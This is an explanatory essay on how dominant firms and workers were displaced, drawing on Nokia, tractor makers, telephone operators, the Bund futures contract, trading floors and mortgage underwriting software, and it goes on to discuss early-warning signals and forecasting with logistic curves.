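In November 2007 Forbes magazine asked on its cover whether anyone could catch Nokia, the Finnish company that then sold about 40 per cent of mobile phones and more than half of smartphones worldwide. Apple had released the first iPhone that summer. Nokia was strong in hardware and had built touchscreen prototypes, but it was slow to see how much buyers would value apps.

The Cato Institute presents its figures for Nokia's decline as shares of the whole mobile market, but they are shares of the smartphone market. The figures match quarterly counts by the research firm IDC, which also give the number of phones.

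| Quarter | Nokia smartphones sold | Nokia's share | Apple and Samsung's share | ln(Apple and Samsung/Nokia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 20.8 million | 38.6% | 19.4% | −0.7 |
| Late 2010 | 28.3 million | 28.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 |
| Early 2012 | 11.9 million | 8.2% | 53.3% | 1.9 |

Nokia's decline showed first in its market share, and clearly only in its share of smartphones, because it still sold huge numbers of simple phones. During 2010 its smartphone sales rose by 36 per cent while its share of that market fell by more than a quarter. Nokia's total revenue, including network equipment, fell from €51.1 billion in 2007 to €41.0 billion in 2009, which looked like an effect of the recession. It rose to €42.4 billion in 2010, which looked like a recovery, but fell to €30.2 billion in 2012.

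The decline sped up, with the last column of the table rising by 0.6 in the first year and by about 1.6 a year after that. In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would abandon its own smartphone software for Microsoft's, many months before it had a Microsoft phone to sell. That gave buyers and app developers a reason to leave at once. The timing fits a decline triggered by Nokia's own announcement. Tipping would look similar, since apps attract buyers and buyers attract developers, and three readings are too few to tell the two apart. Even the first year's pace was slightly faster than that of detergent replacing soap, the fastest substitution on Fisher and Pry's list.

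Nokia agreed in 2013 to sell its phone business to Microsoft. By then it had 3 per cent of the market and a fifth of its 2007 stock-market value. The company continued to make network equipment, so a list of bankrupt firms would not include it.

Myspace, an American social network, declined in a similar way. It had 73 per cent of visits to social networking sites in early 2008 by one estimate, and 30 per cent of the market at the end of 2009 by another. Its American audience peaked in December 2008, when Facebook had already overtaken it worldwide. Commentators in 2007 had called Myspace a natural monopoly because a network becomes more useful as people join, but it also becomes less useful as they leave.

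### The tractor makers

The number of American tractor makers collapsed just as tractors were displacing horses. Gas Engine Magazine's *As I Saw It Part VI* counts 142 in 1918, 186 in 1921 and 47 in 1929. Between 1921 and 1929, three-quarters of the makers disappeared while output tripled.

Farm prices crashed after the First World War. Dahlstrom's *After the Tractor Wars* reports that makers built 73,200 tractors in 1921, down from 203,207 in 1920. Henry Ford then cut the price of his Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922. Most rivals could not match the cut, and according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, International Harvester was the only large competitor that did. Deere & Company lost $2.7 million in 1921 and did not earn a profit on tractors until 1926.

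Dahlstrom puts more than 160 companies in the tractor business in 1925, when sales had recovered after the slump and the price war. If that count is right, most of the makers that left did so more than two or three years after the slump, in a growing market. He stresses the rising cost of designing, selling and servicing a good tractor, and the mergers firms used to try to meet it. The early slump may have weakened firms that left years afterwards.

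The starting number is also doubtful. Commercial Motor's *Tractor Production in the United States* reports a government survey in which 90 manufacturers built 203,207 tractors in 1920. The survey's compilers believed they had reached at least 99 per cent of the industry. Lists with 186 names may include firms that had only announced a tractor or built a few. Measured from 90, the fall to 47 is about half.

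Many of these firms had small market shares. White calculates that makers outside the eight leading companies built 28 per cent of wheeled tractors in the 1910s, 9 per cent in the 1920s and 3 per cent in the 1930s. Dozens of firms could therefore disappear in the late 1920s without much effect on who supplied farmers.

Ford had the largest change in share, from 44 per cent of American wheeled tractors in the 1920s to none in the 1930s, but competitors did not drive it out. It stopped American production in 1928 because it needed the factory space for a new car, the Model A. Its tractor, the Fordson, had hardly changed in a decade, while International Harvester had responded to the price war with better machines, including the Farmall. The Fordson might have lost its lead even if Ford had kept making it.

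Most of the companies that succeeded in tractors were incumbents from a related industry. Olmstead and Rhode observe that every successful tractor maker except Ford came from the farm-equipment industry. Car companies knew more about engines, but makers of ploughs and harvesters had dealers in farming districts and heard from farmers what needed improving. The equipment makers could evidently learn to build engines more easily than car companies could learn to serve farms.

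### Do recessions clear out weak firms?

Economists have long suspected that recessions have a *cleansing* effect. When demand falls, the least productive firms are the first to make losses, and their closure frees workers and customers for more productive firms. If so, a recession would speed up the displacement of incumbents that were already falling behind. But a recession may also protect weak incumbents. Banks lend less, so a productive firm with heavy debts may fail while an unproductive one with savings survives. Fewer new firms start up, so weak incumbents face less competition.

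In their 2016 paper *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, Lucia Foster, Cheryl Grim and John Haltiwanger used records of American businesses to test whether recessions shift jobs towards more productive employers, measuring productivity at manufacturing plants. In the downturns before 2007, jobs moved between employers faster than usual, and the movement favoured productive plants even more than in normal times. In the Great Recession of 2007–2009, the pace of movement fell, largely because firms created so few jobs, and the movement that did occur raised productivity less than in earlier recessions. A deeper slump therefore does not necessarily sort strong firms from weak ones more thoroughly. The financial crisis is a plausible reason for the difference, but one recession is not enough evidence to establish this.

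During the pandemic, governments supported firms on a large scale. Mathieu Cros, Anne Epaulard and Philippe Martin found in 2021 that far fewer French firms than usual went bankrupt in 2020, but that low productivity and high debt predicted failure about as well as they had in 2019. State support had reduced the number of failures, but weaker firms were still more likely to fail. A recession can thus hasten or postpone the exit of weak incumbents, depending on what lenders and governments do.

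Many firms can also disappear without a recession. The number of American tyre makers more than halved between 1922 and 1929 while the industry's output grew. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* fits a model to this episode and finds that car sales do not explain it. The evidence points to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. New firms entered to exploit it, and those that failed to master the technology left. A costly new standard of production probably mattered for both the tractor makers and the tyre makers. The dates of failure alone might not reveal this, because the tractor makers failed during a farm slump and the tyre makers failed without an obvious shock.

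### What company histories and large datasets leave out

People write company histories after they know who lost. Blank writes in *Blind to Disruption* that of more than 4,000 American carriage makers, only Studebaker switched to cars, and he attributes the failure of the rest partly to pride and short-sightedness. He gives no sources for the count and later mentions three companies that survived. Even if the count is right, it does not show that the others chose badly. To judge that, we would need to know how many carriage makers tried to build cars and lost their money, and what became of owners who sold their workshops in time.

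The choice of examples can favour either side of an argument. To show that regulators should not fear today's technology companies, the Cato Institute collected cases of dominant firms that fell and left out those that lasted. King and Baatartogtokh's experts already knew the outcomes, which may have influenced their view of whether an incumbent could have responded.

Employment records cover firms that failed as well as those that survived, so researchers can use them to measure how often firms close. In the American data that Garcia-Macia and colleagues used, about 6 per cent of firms with above-average employment closed each year, compared with about 8 per cent of smaller ones. At those rates, 54 per cent of the larger firms and 43 per cent of the smaller ones would survive for ten years. Larger firms were somewhat safer, but much less so than if firms closed only after rivals had taken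 their products one by one.

The same records contain almost nothing about causes. Hart-Parr ceased to be a separate company in a 1929 merger, but its tractors stayed on sale under the name Oliver Hart-Parr. A change of ownership like that can look like a failure in a list of firms. Ford's departure from tractors would not be recorded as an exit, because the company went on making cars. Employee counts can show that a firm shrank, but not whether customers preferred a rival, a bank withdrew a loan or the owner retired.

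Igami's study of disk drives partly avoids both problems. It follows incumbents and entrants through the same change of technology, so it can compare early movers with late ones, and its data are detailed enough to weigh one motive against another. Few industries have left such good records, and the disk drive industry is unusual. Christensen wrote that no other industry in business history had seen changes so "pervasive, rapid, and unrelenting".

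## People replaced by machines at switchboards, in offices and on trading floors

Some displaced incumbents were people, and a few of them made decisions for a living. Telephone operators connected calls by hand, clerks kept records, floor traders agreed prices face to face, and mortgage underwriters judged which borrowers would repay. Unlike horses, people can retrain, move away or go on strike. The US census also recorded their occupations every ten years.

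### Telephone operators

In 1920 most American callers relied on an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and operators were about half of its staff. Nearly all of them were young, white, American-born women. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many women held the job at some point. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that about 14 per cent of such women born around 1900 did.

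Inventors built a mechanical alternative to switchboard operators in the early 1890s. The caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that set a series of switches at the telephone exchange. For 25 years AT&T found operators cheaper and better. But each new subscriber had to be able to reach all the existing ones, so switchboards became unwieldy as cities grew. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended dial service for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by up to 80 per cent.

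AT&T replaced manual switchboards with dial equipment gradually across the United States. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of its network in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940. On a logistic curve, that growth implies about 38 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. The last manual exchange closed in 1978. But in any one city, after two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the switchboards and connected the new equipment within minutes.

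Similar cities switched at very different dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such differences to separate the effect of the switch from everything else that was happening to young women's work. They compared about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. In simplified form, their equation is

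Y(c,t) = β·D(c,t) + a(c) + b(t) + controls + error

Y is an outcome in city c and year t, such as the percentage of young women with jobs. D is 0 before the city's switch and 1 afterwards. The term a(c) accounts for lasting differences between cities and b(t) for nationwide changes, so β measures how much more the outcome changed in cities that switched. The estimate would be misleading if those cities had already been following a different trend. Larger cities switched earlier, so the researchers adjusted for city size, and they found that employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch.

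After a switch to machines, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. Census figures in the same paper show that this drop was not visible in national totals for a long time.

| Census year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Young women's share of telephone-industry operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
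| 1920 | 134,600 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 41,200 | 28% |

The last column counts white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. The network grew so fast during the 1920s that the number of operators in the industry rose by a third, even as almost a third of AT&T's telephones moved to dial. In the 1930s the total number of operators, including those at private switchboards in hotels and large firms, fell by only 5 per cent. But within the telephone industry, the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60 per cent, while the number of other operators rose by almost half. The workforce aged, as the horse herd had, because recruitment fell much faster than the total number of operators. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed an operator, and telephone companies gave this more complex work to experienced staff.

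### Serving operators and the women who came after them

Feigenbaum and Gross wanted to find out what happened to women who were already operators, but most changed their surnames when they married, which made them hard to follow from one census to the next. Using family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website, they traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

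Even where telephone exchanges were not automated, only about a quarter of operators still worked as operators in the industry ten years later. Automation reduced that share by a further 8 percentage points, or about a third. Women who were over 25 at the start lost the most, as automation made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later. Among women of all ages who still worked, about one in ten was in a lower-paid occupation because of automation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The census did not record individual wages until 1940, so these figures miss any pay cut within an occupation.

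High turnover probably limited the damage. If 40 per cent of operators left each year and all were equally likely to leave, a company that stopped hiring three years before a switch would have lost 78 per cent of its staff by then, about the reduction AT&T's engineers expected. But the women who stayed longest had made a career of the job, so those still there at the switch would have been the ones with the most to lose.

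Girls who reached working age after a switch did better. The share of young women with jobs barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 and the share employed as typists or secretaries by 0.5. The youngest were more likely to go into restaurant work, which paid less.

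The estimated effect on employment is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, and the operators' jobs that disappeared amounted to 0.66 points. The employment figures alone are therefore consistent with none of the would-be operators finding other work, though the growth in restaurant and secretarial jobs makes that unlikely. The effect on wages is even less certain and could be as large as 10 per cent in either direction.

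Feigenbaum and Gross tried to explain why other jobs appeared. Dial service did not make businesses noticeably more productive, and telephone companies usually raised their charges after a switch. Young white women did not push other groups out of office or restaurant work either. Most of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. The researchers suggest that employers such as doctors and lawyers had wanted stenographers but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. This explanation fits the evidence for secretaries but not for waitresses, whose numbers grew in places that already employed them.

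New work also depended on the local economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a switch to automatic exchanges. The Depression made the operators' displacement more harmful in those cities, but it slowed automation overall because AT&T invested less.

### Routine jobs that disappeared in recessions

Later American evidence suggests that recessions can also hasten automation. Economists call a job *routine* if it consists mainly of following set procedures, as in assembly work or bookkeeping. Machines and overseas workers have taken over many such jobs since the 1980s. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued in 2012 that this happened in steps, rather than gradually as researchers had long assumed. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) summarises their finding that the vast majority of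 the decline in middle-skill jobs took place during recessions. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–2009, employment was slow to recover only in these occupations.

One explanation is that reorganising costs less when business is slow. Suppose a machine would save a firm £30,000 a year, but installing it stops work for a month. The lost month costs £50,000 in sales in a boom and £10,000 in a slump. A firm that expects a slump next year gains £10,000 by waiting, because it gives up £30,000 of savings to avoid £40,000 of disruption. If many firms reason this way, improvements that accumulated over years of growth all take effect in the same bad year, so the job losses come during the recession even though the machines' advantage existed before it.

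Hershbein and Kahn tested whether employers changed what they wanted from workers after the Great Recession. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 American metropolitan areas. To measure how badly the recession hit each area, they took its mix of industries before the recession and calculated how employment would have changed if each industry had followed its national trend:

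predicted growth = sum over industries of (industry's local share of jobs × its national growth rate)

The shock to an area is the drop in this figure between 2006 and 2009. Using the prediction instead of actual job losses guards against confusing the recession with local events, such as people moving in or out. The main equation is then

Y(m,t) − Y(m,2007) = α(t)·shock(m) + year effect + controls + error

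Here Y is, for example, the share of advertisements in area m that specify a certain level of education, and α(t) measures how far hard-hit areas had diverged from others by year t.

Job advertisements in hard-hit areas (at the 90th percentile of the shock) became about 5 percentage points more likely to include education or experience requirements than those in lightly hit areas (at the 10th percentile), and 2 to 3 points more likely to include computer or analytical skill requirements. Most of the difference remained in 2015, when unemployment in the two kinds of area had converged. Firms in hard-hit areas also bought relatively more personal computers, and the firms that invested more were more likely to raise their requirements.

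In areas hit hard by the recession, employment in routine manual jobs fell early and stayed low. Clerical, administrative and sales employment did not fall relative to other areas, but employers asked for more skill in these occupations and paid modestly more. The recession seems to have changed the content of office jobs without reducing their number, so the people who lost out may have been those who no longer qualified, which employment counts would not show.

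### Did the recessions really cause the timing?

Employers may also have raised their requirements simply because so many people were looking for work. A firm that wants a receptionist can insist on a degree if graduates are applying. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary of the research, gives three reasons why this opportunism is unlikely to be the main cause: the higher requirements outlasted the slump, accompanied new investment and were concentrated in routine occupations. Other estimates attribute 18 to 25 per cent of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the larger supply of unemployed workers, so both explanations can be partly right.

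The data include no advertisements from 2008 or 2009 and only one year from before the recession, so Hershbein and Kahn could not check whether requirements were already rising faster in the hard-hit areas. Their comparison between areas also cannot show how many routine jobs the whole country would have lost without a recession. The advertisements show what employers asked for, which may not match the people they hired.

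Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan questioned Jaimovich and Siu's pattern in 2015, pointing out that many middle-skill jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in any recession, with or without new machines. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels looked for the same pattern in recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 developed countries. They found that industries with more routine work had not regained jobs more slowly after recent recessions. Those countries were adopting similar technology, so something particular to the United States, such as how easily firms can dismiss workers, may explain part of the American timing.

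The telephone evidence is another reason for caution. Firms lose less by interrupting work in a slump, but money for new equipment is also scarce. Dial exchanges and tractors needed large investments, and the Depression slowed the adoption of both. Software that a firm already owns, or can rent cheaply, is more likely to spread in a slump. This difference would reconcile the two sets of findings, though nobody has tested it on both periods with the same method.

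### How the Bund left London

A *futures contract* commits two parties to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. In September 1988 the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) began trading a futures contract on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond, and it soon became the exchange's largest contract. LIFFE's traders worked by *open outcry*, shouting and signalling to one another in a pit. In 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt started a rival contract on a system that matched buyers with sellers by computer.

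By 1993 DTB had 24 per cent of the trade, mostly from German banks, while orders from London and the United States went mainly to LIFFE. The split was much the same four years later. *Battle of the bourses* (Callaway, 1998) reports that LIFFE's share then fell from 75 per cent to 10 per cent in twelve months. On 5 June 1998 the traders in the Bund pit stopped work and held a moment of silence for their contract.

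On these figures, the logarithm of DTB's share divided by LIFFE's rose by about 0.05 between 1993 and mid-1997, and then by 3.3 in the next year. That last rise was about twice as fast as Nokia's steepest decline in smartphones. The feedback probably came from *liquidity*, the ease of trading quickly without moving the price. Liquidity is greatest where most traders are, so it favors the larger exchange until enough of them leave, and then it favors the rival.

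A threshold explains why LIFFE fell so quickly, but not why DTB first held a quarter of the market for four years. In the simple threshold model, an entrant is always either gaining or losing share. German banks probably gave DTB steady business that did not attract London's traders. To grow further, it had to win customers elsewhere. In 1996 DTB began an aggressive campaign for new customers, and European rules and American regulators allowed it to put its screens in other countries. Traders in London or Chicago could then deal in Frankfurt without going there, whereas trading in LIFFE's pit meant being there in person.

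*Competition between Exchanges*, by Cantillon and Yin, examined individual trading firms' choices using records of which exchanges they had joined and data on each exchange's prices, marketing and products. An earlier version, *How and when do markets tip?*, attributes the outcome mainly to a "market coverage" effect, which came from combining electronic trading with access across the European Union. DTB's reach thus seems to have been the most important factor in getting it to the point where traders followed one another. The euro's introduction in January 1999 may have added to Frankfurt's appeal. The contest over the Bund is a single case, so it cannot show whether the market would have tipped at the same share under different rules.

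LIFFE's traders had more power to protect themselves than telephone operators. Members owned the exchange, and many of them earned their living in the pits, so they had reason to vote against electronic trading. They could keep machines off the floor, but they couldn't stop customers from trading elsewhere. One London futures manager told Callaway that LIFFE had been "very overconfident". In 1998 LIFFE moved what remained of its Bund trading onto screens, and by the end of 2000 it had closed its last pits.

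DTB's computers matched orders, but in the 1990s people still decided nearly all of the prices at which they would buy or sell. As the pits emptied, some LIFFE traders continued from desks, where skill at reading faces and shouting over a crowd was no longer useful. Programs that also set the prices came to dominate trading later.

### The floors that closed in March 2020

Chicago's futures pits lasted longer, but their owner, CME Group, closed most of them in 2015, when trading in the pits accounted for about 1 per cent of its futures volume. Options traders remained on the floor. An *option* gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a set price, and traders often combine several in one deal, which is easier to negotiate in person. CME closed the trading floor on 13 March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in May 2021 it announced that most of the pits would never reopen. The exception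 was the pit for options on Eurodollar interest rates, which had reopened in August 2020.

Cboe, another Chicago exchange, closed its options floor at almost the same time and reopened it in June 2020. The New York Stock Exchange shut its floor on 23 March and began to let people back on 26 May. The pandemic had emptied all three exchanges' floors within ten days. Options pits with complicated deals to negotiate reopened, as did the New York floor, which still had a role in setting prices. In most of CME's pits, the pandemic completed a takeover by electronic trading that was already nearly finished.

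A temporary shock can still matter at that stage. Before March 2020, an exchange that wanted to close a pit had to justify the decision to the people who worked there, but after a year of closure it was up to them to justify reopening it. By then customers had learned to manage without the pit, some traders had left, and the exchange knew how much it saved. An incumbent that survives partly through habit may not return after an interruption, even if it could have lasted for years without one.

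The New York closure also allowed researchers to measure what people on the floor contributed. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Rösch compared stocks that normally traded with the floor's help to similar stocks that did not, before and after the closure. Computers already handled most trading and kept the market open throughout. But without the floor, the affected stocks had wider *spreads* (the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell), and their prices strayed further from the values they later settled at.

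The floor reopened in stages, with brokers returning before the *designated market makers*, firms that commit to keeping trading orderly in particular stocks. The researchers concluded from this staggered return that people who met in person passed on useful information that algorithms lacked. The date of the closure weakens the evidence, because the Federal Reserve announced enormous emergency support the same day. Comparing two groups of stocks removes the announcement's effect only if both groups responded to it in the same way. They may not have, because the New York exchange lists more banks and oil companies than its main rival.

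If the result is right, people can still add something after machines have taken over most of the work, but they may still lose their jobs. An exchange pays to run its trading floor, while investors get much of the benefit through narrower spreads, so an owner could close a floor that was worth keeping. The measurement also covers only one form of trading in one unusual spring, and it gives little idea of how long the advantage will last as the algorithms improve.

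### When people keep the signature

Mortgage underwriters, who decide whether a borrower is likely enough to repay, kept their jobs while software took over most of that judgment. Until the 1990s, American underwriters read each application and weighed income, debts, savings and past payments against written guidelines. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders, introduced systems that weighed these factors statistically. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the software either accepted the loan or referred it to a person.

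Underwriters still checked the documents and approved the loans, and they could refuse a loan that the software accepted. Approving an applicant whom the software had not accepted was harder, because the underwriter had to review the whole file and defend the decision if the borrower defaulted. Accepted loans also needed less paperwork. Underwriters kept the right to decide, but following the software became quicker and safer than overruling it.

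They also had good reason to trust it. Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn reported in 2002 that Freddie Mac's system predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, and that this let it approve more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly. The study used Freddie Mac's own data and software and predated the housing crash, so it does not show how well the system judged risk in a collapsing market. But if the software was more accurate, an underwriter who often overruled it would have made worse decisions.

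This loss of authority does not appear in employment figures. A manager who stops typing letters but still decides what they say has lost a task and kept the authority that went with it. An underwriter who signs whatever the software accepts still has the task of signing, but no longer makes the decision. One way to tell the two cases apart is to check how often the person overrides the recommendation and whether the override stands. However, few overrides could mean either that the person has stopped exercising judgment or that the recommendations are good.

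As these machines took over tasks, people kept control of the rules, but that control became more concentrated. Authority over mortgages moved from thousands of underwriters to the much smaller number of people at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac who chose the data, set the standard for acceptance and could change both. Managers at AT&T's operating companies decided when each city would switch to dial, and CME's executives decided which pits would reopen.

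Losing a task can weaken people who never had formal authority. Telephone operators could not set AT&T's policy, but they could interrupt its service by striking. In April 1919 operators in New England struck for nearly a week, halted most of the region's service and won higher pay. A dial exchange would have kept local calls going without them. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities whose operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940 than otherwise similar cities. They doubt that unions drove the decision to adopt dial, since AT&T had replaced independent unions with company ones in the early 1920s and city size explains far more. Whatever AT&T's motive, each conversion to dial reduced the number of calls that a strike could interrupt.

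## Which early indicators would have given warning

A useful warning sign appears before the incumbent loses its position and does not appear when the incumbent is safe. The cases so far are mostly evidence about the first requirement, because nearly all of them end in a takeover. Ecologists have tested both requirements for one group of signs that are supposed to show that a population is close to a sudden collapse.

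### Slower recovery before a collapse

A population in a stable position returns to its usual size after a bad winter. Near a tipping point the return takes longer, because whatever pulls the population back has weakened. Ecologists call this *critical slowing down*. In a simple version, x is the population's distance from its usual size, and each year

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + e(t)

where e is a random disturbance and φ is the *autocorrelation*, the degree to which one year's value resembles the last. If φ is 0.5, a shock shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in four years. If φ is 0.9, that takes 22 years. Old shocks then linger when new ones arrive, so the population also swings more widely. Its variance equals the variance of the disturbances divided by 1 − φ², so it is 1.3 times theirs when φ is 0.5 and 5.3 times theirs when φ is 0.9. An observer who knows nothing about the cause can therefore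 watch for rising autocorrelation and rising variance.

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment that produced such a collapse in yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside themselves, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours release, and sparse populations grow more slowly than denser ones. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture, such as 1 part in 750, to fresh food. This dilution acted like a death rate. At moderate dilutions, only cultures above a critical density survived. When the researchers moved less than about 1 part in 1,600, every culture died out.

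As the dilution approached the point of collapse, fluctuations relative to the average more than quadrupled in size, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution of about 1 part in 1,000, well short of the collapse. When the researchers added salt for a day, cultures under light dilution recovered and those under heavier dilution died out. The fluctuations did not become more lopsided, which had been proposed as another warning sign.

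The yeast experiment is strong evidence that recovery can slow before a collapse. But Dai and colleagues tracked at least 46 cultures at each dilution and held the dilution constant while they measured, whereas someone observing a species or an industry has only one population, in changing conditions. The yeast also had no competitor, so the experiment tested collapse without displacement.

### Warnings in simulations and lakes

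*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) examines the effect of testing these signs on populations already known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions, where the tipping point never came closer, and selected 266 that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a chance collapse requires several downward steps in quick succession, and these look like slow recovery.

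Judging a warning sign only by remembered defeats invites the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. In "Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy", Boettiger and Hastings fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point. The method raised no false alarms in 266 cases, but it works only for the kind of tipping point that the model describes.

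Tests that include only known shifts, like those in the five freshwater ecosystems that Gsell et al. (2016) studied, can count missed warnings but reveal much less about false ones. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) used 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea, averaging 39 years in length, whether or not anything dramatic had happened. They looked for turning points, where a trend changed between rising, level and falling, and checked whether variance or autocorrelation had risen in the ten years before.

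The counts imply that a turning point followed about 15 per cent of rises in variance, and that such a rise preceded only about 20 per cent of turning points. The corresponding figures for autocorrelation were slightly better, at 21 and 24 per cent. The test was broad, since some turning points were recoveries and many may have had nothing to do with tipping.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, first sorted the changes in nine lakes, treating plant and animal plankton separately, and classified only four of the 18 cases as true tipping points. The most common method, which follows one group of organisms through a moving window of time, classified yearly records correctly only 29 per cent of the time. The best method combined several groups and reached 71 per cent, but the plausible range ran from 47 to 87 per cent,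 so it may have been no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model detected 92 per cent of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but also gave false alarms in 80 per cent of the other records.

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of these methods, recommends treating the signals as reasons to investigate further. That seems right for lakes, where tipping sometimes occurs, but displacement presents a more basic difficulty.

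### Why a smooth replacement need give no signal

Recovery can slow down only if there is a stable position to recover to. When the entrant's share follows a straight line on a logit scale, there is no such position, because the entrant gains share from the day it arrives. An epidemic that halves the incumbents shifts the line up permanently, so there is no recovery to measure. *Early warning signals* (2013) illustrates the general point with a diagram in which rapid shifts, tipping points and slowing recovery only partly overlap.

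Even where recovery does slow, it may do so in a population that nobody is watching. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, while entrants are rare, incumbents recover from a hard winter at the rate r₁, however close the entrants are to being able to invade. Only the entrants' dynamics slow. A few entrants die out at the rate r₂(β·K₁/K₂ − 1), which falls to zero as invasion becomes possible. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found collapses without the usual warning signs in fairly simple ecological models, and also traced their absence to the direction in which the system loses stability.

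The earlier example of a steadily improving entrant shows that the signal would be hard to use. The entrant's share stopped falling in year 5, at 0.88 per cent, and reached 50 per cent in year 36. Slower fading of its temporary gains would have given 31 years' notice, but only to someone who could measure small changes in a share below 1 per cent.

Rising variance can also accompany a smooth takeover. If the logit of the entrant's share rises in a straight line, a disturbance of fixed size to the logit moves the share f by about f(1 − f) times that size. As the entrant grows from 1 to 3 per cent, the swings in its share almost triple and their variance grows nearly ninefold, even though there is no tipping point. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs without a tipping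 point.

A stalemate doesn't prove that the incumbent is safe either. In *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition*, Chatterjee and Acharyya (2022) found that a contest takes longer to settle the closer its starting numbers are to the dividing line between a win for one side and a win for the other. In the earlier model with a 20 per cent threshold, an entrant that starts at 20.1 per cent takes about 35 years longer to win than one that starts at 21 per cent.

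Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for slowing recovery from shocks while the shift to electric cars was still under way. They used daily figures from Auto Trader, a British car-selling website, for the share of advert views that went to electric cars between 2018 and mid-2023. Interest jumped when the government brought forward its ban on new petrol cars in November 2020, then fell back quickly. It jumped again when fuel prices rose sharply in June 2022, but took more than six times as long to fall back. Variance and autocorrelation also rose.

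The result fits a market in which petrol cars were losing their dominance, but interest may have lasted longer because fuel can stay expensive for weeks, while an announcement is news for only a few days. The researchers acknowledge that such jumps are not the random noise their method assumes. Electric cars' share of new sales, reported in the same paper, was already a simpler warning sign. It rose from 0.7 per cent in 2019 to 16.5 per cent in 2023, a logit slope of 0.83 a year, which is steeper than for any substitution on Fisher and Pry's list.

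### Forecasting from the first few per cent

A logit line drawn through two readings of an entrant's share gives an estimate of when it will take over, but the estimate can be years off. Olmstead and Rhode report American farm census figures showing that 3.6 per cent of farms had tractors in 1920 and 7.4 per cent in 1925. A logit line through those figures reaches half of all farms in about 1942, but tractors reached that share in about 1951.

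The same forecast made separately for each of the nine census regions has much larger errors. In six regions it is 9 to 16 years too early. It is almost exactly right for the band of states from Minnesota and the Dakotas to Kansas and Missouri, and seven years too late for Texas and its neighbours. In the Mountain states, where adoption barely changed between the two counts, it puts the halfway point in 1993, when the actual date was about 1946. Waiting for the 1930 national figure would have helped little, because the Depression then slowed sales, so the forecast would still have been seven years too early.

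The choice of measure matters as much as the fit, because a forecast could be right about one measure and badly wrong about another. Tractors supplied half of the pulling power on farms by about 1934, 17 years before half of farms had one, partly because larger farms bought first.

This kind of test, which makes forecasts as if from a past date, is called *hindcasting*. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) applies it to the costs of many technologies to measure predictive power, which a good fit to past data does not measure. A related study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), points out that multiple forecasts made from the same record are not independent. The tractor regions have a similar weakness because they shared one national economy.

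Simulations confirm that early data are a poor guide to where a curve will end. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, draws on about 35,000 fits to artificial data. Its rule of thumb applies only when the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that forecasts are most useful at the start of a technology's growth, when these fits are least certain.

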